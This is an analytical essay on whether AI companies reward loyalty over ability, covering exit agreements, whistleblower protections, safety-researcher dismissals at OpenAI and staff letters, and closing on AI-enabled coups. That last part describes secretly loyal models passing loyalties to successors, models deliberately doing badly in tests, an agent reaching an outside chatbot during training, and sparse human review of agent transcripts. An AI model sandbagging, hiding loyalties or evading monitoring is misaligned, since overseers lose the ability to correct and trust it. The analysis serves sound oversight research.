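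There is no direct evidence that AI companies give up ability for loyalty. No public dataset records whom their leaders passed over, what directors asked to see, or which warnings never reached the top. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's leadership comes from one crisis and a lawsuit between rivals, and they have nothing comparable for most of its competitors. Former employees could fill some of the gaps, but some signed exit agreements with penalties for criticising the company they left.

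## Equity, exit agreements and dismissal at AI developers

Former employees of an AI company can describe how its leaders behave without fearing for their jobs, but they may still hold much of their wealth in its shares. An army officer who escapes abroad is usually out of his ruler's reach, whereas a company can keep some influence over former employees through the contracts they signed when they left.

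### How equity can buy silence

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, a share in the company. This pay can become a means of control in five steps:

1. The company grants a new employee equity on top of her salary.
2. The equity vests, or becomes hers, in stages over several years. If she leaves early, she loses whatever hasn't vested.
3. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. She can often turn hers into cash only when the company arranges a sale, and the company decides who may take part.
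4. When she leaves, the company gives her an exit agreement that includes a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it.
5. If she refuses to sign, or later breaks the promise, the company threatens a clawback, which means cancelling equity that has already vested.

The first two steps are common in the technology industry and mostly reward people for staying. A clawback goes further by putting pay the employee has already earned at risk.

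Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee receives 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after three. Her 3,000 vested units are worth $500 each, or $1.5 million in total. She knows something that would lower the company's value by 1 per cent if she published it. Without an exit agreement, publishing it would cost her $15,000. With a clawback clause in such an agreement, she could lose the full $1.5 million. Even if she thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the company would enforce the clause, her expected loss would be about $300,000, twenty times what she would lose without the agreement.

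The company might never have to cancel anyone's equity if the threat of doing so frightens everyone into silence. It could also let her keep her units but exclude her from every sale, so she would own $1.5 million on paper that she couldn't turn into cash.

Such terms work even on people with good outside options, which worry the dictator in Zakharov's model. A talented researcher can take another job whenever she likes, but she still loses her equity if she criticises the company. However, the terms secure only her silence. She can despise the chief executive and refuse to help him without losing her equity.

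### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff would lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company, and that the agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

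Altman said he was "embarrassed" and had not known about the provision, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But if he did not know about it, the people who ran the exit process had not made sure he was aware of it.

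On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company and removed that clause from its exit paperwork, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports.

The release did not cover people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are the most likely to have had the bargaining power to get such a promise, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff quiet. The message also covered the cancellation of equity but not the right to sell it. OpenAI changed its sales rules that June so that current and former employees could take part on equal terms.

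Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's secrets. Nondisclosure agreements are standard at technology companies and easier to defend than nondisparagement agreements, because they protect particular facts, such as how a model works. A nondisparagement agreement can forbid someone to say that the chief executive is reckless, even if she bases this entirely on public information.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

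In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

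Under the commission's rules, no one may impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Terms like those in the complaint could therefore be illegal even if OpenAI had never enforced them. But the commission's job is to protect investors, so its rules give little help to an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to think investors were misled.

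### Other developers' agreements

Anthropic had used nondisparagement agreements too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that it had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun removing them that June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. If the company's own account is accurate, its former staff had less to lose by speaking out than OpenAI's did.

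Less is public about the rest of the industry. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press exposed its exit terms.

### Jacob Coxon leaves before vesting

Ordinary vesting can also make it costly to leave and speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months and his first equity would have vested after six. He gave up that equity by leaving when he did, without Anthropic having to cancel anything.

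Jacob Coxon's warning is more credible because he gained nothing from Anthropic's valuation and gave up money to speak when he did. But he still had equity in OpenAI, his former employer, so he had less to lose than a colleague with no other savings and could in theory have profited from damage to Anthropic. That motive seems unlikely, because he criticized both companies, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" in a post quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

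Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. His sacrifice is good evidence that his worry was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. Researchers who stay until their equity vests aren't necessarily less sincere, since a warning may be just as useful two months later.

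### Which warnings the law protects

Most whistleblower laws do not cover a warning like Coxon's, because it does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. That section covers reports of illegal conduct, but not reports of serious dangers that no law forbids.

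In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter that called for a "right to warn". Lawmakers have since tried to fill the gap. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress that May. The table compares the three:

| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
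|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force in California | In force in California since January 2026 | Federal bill, not yet law |
| Who has protection | Employees generally | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | Violations of any law | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 itself | Violations of federal law, security failures and "substantial and specific" dangers |
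| Whom they may tell | Government, or superiors in the company | Government, or superiors in the company | Regulators, Congress, or superiors in the company |

SB 53 is narrow in two ways. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, because managing safety risks isn't her job. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a danger also counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee may have trouble judging whether an accident would kill 10 people or 60.

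The federal bill would avoid this problem because it has no such threshold. An employee would only need a reasonable belief that the danger existed. If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for damages. LawAI warns that companies can use contracts to neutralise whistleblower laws, but the bill would stop them from making employees sign away these rights.

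Even so, the remedies might not cover what an employee stands to lose. Suppose the employee in the earlier illustration earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work after her company punished her for a report. Double back pay would bring her $600,000. To recover $1.5 million in cancelled equity, she would have to persuade a court to count it as damages. The bill offers no rewards like those the securities regulator pays, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to pass the bill but has proposed amendments to bring it up to best practice.

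None of the three protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety organisation or a journalist. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. A company has no control over what a private group does with its secrets. But some of these groups now inspect AI companies with permission, and an employee may not know which conversations with them are allowed.

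A whistleblower also has to show why her employer dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to her dismissal. California law makes such cases easier to win. Once a worker shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

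Grassley's bill has moved slowly. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to get his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. It was still pending in November, when Democrats won both houses. If Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters want action on AI but say it is unclear what form that action will take.

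### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on monitoring AI models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In 2025 they led a paper urging companies to keep this reasoning readable.

Both men had also helped investigate a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

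*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

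The investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation, had passed the information on. They found that some of the three had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

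The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. They describe what it told them as follows:

| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way. | Talking to METR was his job. |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations. | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and took out company secrets before sharing a proposal with him. |
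| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. |

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to their communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told National Public Radio the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

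OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang simply having access to the email account. OpenAI may have objected to what Wang did with an email, but Wang says she didn't share its contents with anyone.

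On 8 October the three published a letter warning that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, and to state clearly how staff may deal with the assessors. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

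The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from the three people who lost their jobs, who report what colleagues have told them. The effect is plausible, since anyone at OpenAI who talks to outside researchers now has reason to wonder which conversations are safe. But people who have just lost their jobs tend to hear from colleagues who sympathise, so these reports may not be representative.

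They had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get access to unreleased models, training data and the researchers responsible for them.

The terms still limit what employees' warnings can achieve. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say that it refused. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but an employee who tells an assessor about a problem may need OpenAI to confirm it before the public can hear of it. Wang said she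 worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the assessors what was going on.

### Secrecy or a loyalty test

AI companies have good reasons to guard their designs. A competitor who learned how Astra works could save months of research, and a foreign government might steal the information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic lets METR's staff see far more than most outsiders can, but it also forbids its employees to share model architectures with them.

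A company that enforces secrecy cares about what information got out and who received it, while one that tests loyalty cares about whose side an employee is on and might dismiss a critic for something it would forgive in anyone else. A company can have both motives. As with the corruption charges against Chinese generals, an accusation can be true even if the accused was chosen for political reasons.

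It would help to know how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. The best comparison is with the other employees whom security called in. If some of them had also sent Greenblatt disappearing messages and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. A comparison with everyone who broke the rules could mislead, because OpenAI was looking for people in touch with Greenblatt, and safety researchers are more likely than other staff both to know him and to criticise OpenAI. Suppose that 40 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and that 10 of them had criticised the company in public. Three employees picked at random from the 40 would all be critics only about once in 80 tries, but looking for Greenblatt's contacts would make that result more likely even if OpenAI ignored the criticism.

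A written ban on Signal from before the investigation would support OpenAI, especially if the company had enforced it against people who never criticised it. A rule that investigators first applied to these three would look more like a pretext. Disappearing messages prove little by themselves, because they can help hide a leak or prevent one. Korbak calls them basic security practice, and Sutskever took a similar precaution with the memo he wrote against Altman in 2023.

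Some evidence favours OpenAI. Before the investigation, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it let him say so, so it had evidently tolerated his criticism for a time. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees.

An earlier case supports the opposite conclusion. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Two disputed episodes in two and a half years are too few to establish a pattern at a company with thousands of employees.

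If OpenAI did apply a loyalty test, the reports do not suggest that it tested personal loyalty to Altman. Balesni thinks the company punished him and his colleagues "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he has since said part of him hopes it was just a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

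OpenAI could show its evidence to an independent investigator without publishing any secrets, but it does not seem to have done so. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety. The suit may produce sworn testimony about how OpenAI's managers treated staff who raised concerns, much as Musk's lawsuit did about Altman's removal, although it is not about the three dismissals.

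## Telling commitment to a mission from loyalty to a leader

An employee who believes in an AI company's stated purpose and one who simply follows its chief executive behave alike most of the time, because what the chief executive asks for usually serves that purpose. Both work hard and turn down offers from competitors. They differ only when the chief executive wants something that conflicts with the purpose, such as releasing a model that fails the company's own safety rules.

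When the leader and the mission conflict, many people keep quiet because they are afraid or unsure, so an objection is better evidence of someone's loyalties than silence. Suppose half the staff are committed to the mission and half to the leader, and that in a conflict 60 per cent of the first group object but only 5 per cent of the second. Someone who objects is then 92 per cent likely to be committed to the mission, while someone who keeps quiet is only 70 per cent likely to be loyal to the leader.

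### Five tests

Since outsiders can't observe motives, they can look instead at how a company treats people who disagree with its leader and how much power the leader has over those people.

| Question | Sign that staff can put the mission first | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff opposed the leader and kept their standing? | Known critics keep their jobs and win promotion. | He may tolerate criticism only on matters he cares little about. |
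| Who decides what the mission means? | Someone he can't dismiss can rule that he has departed from it. | A vague mission can fit almost any decision. |
| Can bad news reach the board without him? | Staff have gone to the directors directly and come to no harm. | The directors may be his friends, or unable to remove him. |
| Does pay depend on his favour? | Written rules govern bonuses and share sales. | Staff with many shares may care most about the share price. |
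| Does hiring ask for views or for allegiance? | Interviewers ask what candidates think and hire some who disagree. | Candidates may learn which views to recite. |

Only the first test is based on what people did in a conflict. The other four measure whether opposing the leader would be safe and useful. A company could pass all four even if its staff admire the founder too much to contradict him.

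### Purpose and control at four developers

Anthropic is the most open about hiring for values. On its careers page, it tells applicants to put the mission first and calls the mission the final arbiter of its decisions. On its application forms, it asks candidates why they want to work there. Both concern candidates' views rather than their allegiance to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may doubt that an honest answer would get them the job.

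Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This means people who don't work for Amodei could decide that he had abandoned the mission. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without its members' consent, and its independence will be hard to judge until the trustees and Amodei openly disagree about something important.

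OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's primary duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Neither commitment mentions a leader, but former employees and the company have disagreed about what the mission requires. In 2025 a group of former employees asked California's attorney general, who did not owe his job to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to stop the company's move towards profit, arguing that it threatened the non-profit's mission. A spokesperson told Fortune that the new structure would allow OpenAI to achieve that mission.

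When Meta hired away several OpenAI researchers in 2025 with very large pay offers, Sam Altman told those who remained that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to WIRED. The slogan contrasts belief in a mission with money and leaves out loyalty to a leader. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because he thinks it will make AI safer is also a missionary.

OpenAI has a mixed record on letting bad news reach the board. Sutskever got his memo to the independent directors in 2023, but only in secret. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to board members and the safety committees, according to thezvi, but only after they had lost their jobs.

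At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders. He also set out the purpose of the company's AI work himself, in a 2025 letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. If an employee takes bad news to Meta's directors, they can advise Zuckerberg but can't dismiss him. Meta's staff depend less on their leader for pay than staff at a private company do, because they can sell their shares on a stock exchange.

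Musk controls xAI, and the company's stated aim, to understand the universe, is so broad that hardly any decision of his could conflict with it. But xAI's job advertisements have asked applicants for a "statement of exceptional work", which is evidence of ability rather than of belief in the mission or loyalty to Musk. A company with one dominant owner may still hire on merit, as Egorov and Sonin would expect of a secure ruler.

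Musk's years at OpenAI offer some evidence of how he seeks support. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had demanded full control of OpenAI's planned commercial arm in August 2017. Infobae's *La historia de la salida de Musk de OpenAI, según su CEO* (2026) reports that Musk gave each of his colleagues a Tesla, which Brockman took as an attempt to win them over before the decision. They refused him control anyway. Musk then stopped his regular donations and left the board six months later.

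By Brockman's account, the co-founders put the mission above Musk, their most important donor. But Brockman gave this testimony while Musk was suing him, and refusing Musk also served the founders' own interests. They had wanted to share power and equity equally, and Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. The letter did not yet ask any company to slow down.

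A copy of the first day's list, posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 employed by Anthropic, 330 by OpenAI, 191 by Google and 62 by Meta. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put the eventual total at almost 1,400, which she guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at the leading companies.

The letter is a poor test of whether staff will act apart from their leaders, because many of the leaders signed it too. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety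 slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed could have been following the mission, Amodei or both. Signing is also unlikely to be why Wang was dismissed, since hundreds of her colleagues had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

Even so, 267 people, or 24 per cent, signed anonymously. Six of the thirteen people behind the 2024 "right to warn" letter had done the same, according to The Hill. That letter accused AI companies of silencing their staff, so signing it was riskier. The comparison fits the idea that people hide their names more often when they oppose their employers, but thirteen people are too few to show it, and some of those who hid their names in 2026 may simply have wanted privacy.

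Some signatories left comments that went further than their employers had. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. His comment is better evidence of independence than his signature, because in it he criticised his employer under his own name.

Another letter in 2026 put staff more directly at odds with their leaders. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating a government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The limits they requested could have lost their companies a contract.

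### How OpenAI staff confronted Brockman

OpenAI's staff also objected to how Greg Brockman, the company's president, spent his own money. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

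At a meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the super PAC. One employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that Brockman had given the money in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

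Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had no plans to give more. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours tighter safety rules. The New York Times made Brockman's decision public only at the end of September.

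OpenAI did fairly well on the first test. Jason Wolfe, a researcher who had publicly said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC, still worked there when he signed the July letter. Brockman's critics had opposed someone who could still push out a senior colleague. In August he told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

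But the word "forced" in Lovely's headline may be too strong. The second donation was due in the first quarter of 2026, so Brockman had already let the date pass before the meeting in May. He may have had his own doubts or been responding to earlier complaints. The employees' motives are also mixed. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how association with the group exposed AI companies to public anger, so an employee who cared only about the value of his shares could have wanted Brockman to stop.

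The concession was also fairly easy, because Brockman was giving away his own money and OpenAI lost nothing by distancing itself from him. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and was spending on at least 48 congressional races that autumn, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

The staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that after employees expressed disappointment, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stricter bill. The timing alone can't establish that their complaints caused the change.

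### When the founder defines the mission

Commitment to a mission can make people more or less independent of their leader, but the tests assume it makes them more independent. A company that hires only people who share its view of AI may end up with employees who all overlook the same problems. If the founder also decides what the mission requires, believers may obey him more readily than people who work for the money would, because they think refusing him would betray the cause.

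In July 2025, WIRED reported on a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he expected this to enrich dictators. He argued that the company needed the money to stay at the forefront of AI. An employee who had joined because Anthropic warned about authoritarian governments had to decide whether Amodei was abandoning the mission or explaining what it required. If she trusted him to define the mission, she would accept his answer, and nobody could tell whether she was committed to the mission or just obeying him.

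Anthropic accounts for a large share of the signatures on the July letter even though Google is a far bigger company, which fits the worry about narrow hiring. But the signers' comments suggest that a shared mission leaves room for disagreement. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, while his colleague Luke Bennett wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down together. Both signed the letter, so opinions across the whole company may vary even more.

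A stated mission also gives critics a standard to hold their leader to. OpenAI's former employees could argue that the company was betraying its purpose because it had put that purpose in writing. North Vietnam's officers similarly served a party whose rules did not depend on one commander. Specific commitments help critics most. A leader can claim that almost any policy benefits humanity, but outsiders could see whether OpenAI had kept a commitment to stop competing with a rival.

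The objection weakens the hiring test most. A founder can ask every candidate for sincere views and still end up with obedient staff if he chooses people who agree with him and later tells them what their views imply. The pay test helps only a little, because believers may follow him without pay.

Asking whether staff have opposed the leader is still useful, provided that they opposed something he wanted and that he stood to lose something by giving in. The OpenAI staff who challenged the Illinois bill come closer to meeting these conditions than those who signed a letter alongside their bosses. A lack of open opposition is harder to interpret, since staff who agree with their leader have no reason to oppose him.

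The most reliable questions are who interprets the mission and who can inform the board, because a leader who controls both can mislead even sincere believers. But directors chosen for the same beliefs as the staff may share their blind spots, so a board is a better safeguard if some of its members don't hold those beliefs.

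## When AI systems replace the staff whose loyalty is in question

OpenAI's employees could threaten to resign in 2023 and challenge their president in 2026 because the company needed them. A leader who could replace such people with AI systems would have less reason to listen to them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this idea to countries. They point out that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed one person would let that person stage a coup almost alone.

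### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

A system has a singular loyalty, which need not be secret, if it serves one person or a small group above the law and the institution that uses it. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some of the human engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system will then carry out an unethical order that no law forbids. An army might similarly train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

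A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for somebody else. A chief executive could order the openly loyal systems inside his company to build such a loyalty into their successors. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until it reached the systems an army buys.

Exclusive access means a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps citing security, and use them to plan, persuade or hack. If AI systems also did the research, hardly anyone else would know how capable the newest ones were. A secretly loyal model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests.

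The argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. For the first two dangers to lead to a coup, governments or armies would usually also have to replace people with these systems.

### An able subordinate with nowhere else to go

In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able vizier will accept a smaller bribe because he can tell which plots will succeed. In Zakharov's, an able minister has less reason to stay loyal because he can find work under the next ruler. An AI system that wanted neither money nor a better post could not be bribed and would not care about its prospects under another ruler, so the ruler could pick the most capable system available without making betrayal more likely.

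AI could also end the shortage of trustworthy people. The loyal minorities that Quinlivan studied were too small to fill a large army, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle.

A leader would benefit from replacing staff with AI systems long before those systems could do every job. Suppose a company needs 2,000 researchers. Its chief executive can't fill all those posts with friends. If AI systems did most of the work and he needed only 20 people to supervise them, he could probably fill those 20 posts with friends. The loyalty of the few remaining staff would then matter more than it does now.

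### How much of the work AI already does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about their own use of AI. The researchers work at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code written by its model Claude | More than 90% in November 2026 |
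| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February |
| Anthropic | AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time | About 30,000 in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work for each day of human work in research | 5.7 in November 2026 |

People still direct this work. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas the company measured. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI keeps making it more productive and people keep control of its direction.

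Pistillo and colleagues sometimes claim more than these figures support. In their summary, they take the 26 per cent to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. But a person still approves the output of work that Claude leads, and they themselves say that people still make the consequential decisions. They do have one early sign of a change, a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little more than choose the direction.

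The companies also produced all these numbers themselves. A share of code is weak evidence of how difficult or useful the code was, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey. METR made a fuller assessment that autumn, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, the published version leaves out most of the decisive evidence.

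Companies have a strong motive to give AI more of the work that people still do. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people do 20 days' worth of the work. If AI makes the other 80 days almost instant, the project runs five times faster. If AI then takes over half of the remaining human work, the project runs ten times faster than it did originally. At Anthropic, the main bottleneck by June 2026 was people checking code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

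People already check very little of what the agents do. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and staff read around 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person reviews at most one transcript in a million. If a chief executive gave agents improper orders, few people would therefore know, unless the software flagged the orders and someone he did not control read the flagged transcript.

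### Systems that break the rules

An AI system is useful to a plotter only if its training has made it loyal to him, and companies cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

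Such incidents are better evidence that AI systems may break rules than that they would disobey a leader. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to do well on a test might also break the law to complete a task for its chief executive. But the incidents do show that he couldn't count on it to stop where he wanted.

If training fails, the trade-off between loyalty and competence returns. An able AI system with goals of its own would be more likely to win a fight for power, like the able subordinate in Pantoja and colleagues' model. A cautious leader might prefer a weaker system, or keep the stronger one away from weapons and money, as the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model limits the resources of his best general.

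Copies of one system also share its faults. Suppose each of a ruler's 1,000 guards has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. He can expect about 50 traitors, and the other 950 can deal with them. If he replaces the guards with 1,000 copies of a system that has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes it disloyal, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them are disloyal. He could have systems from several companies watch each other, but he would then depend on the people who run those companies.

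### Flattery and steering

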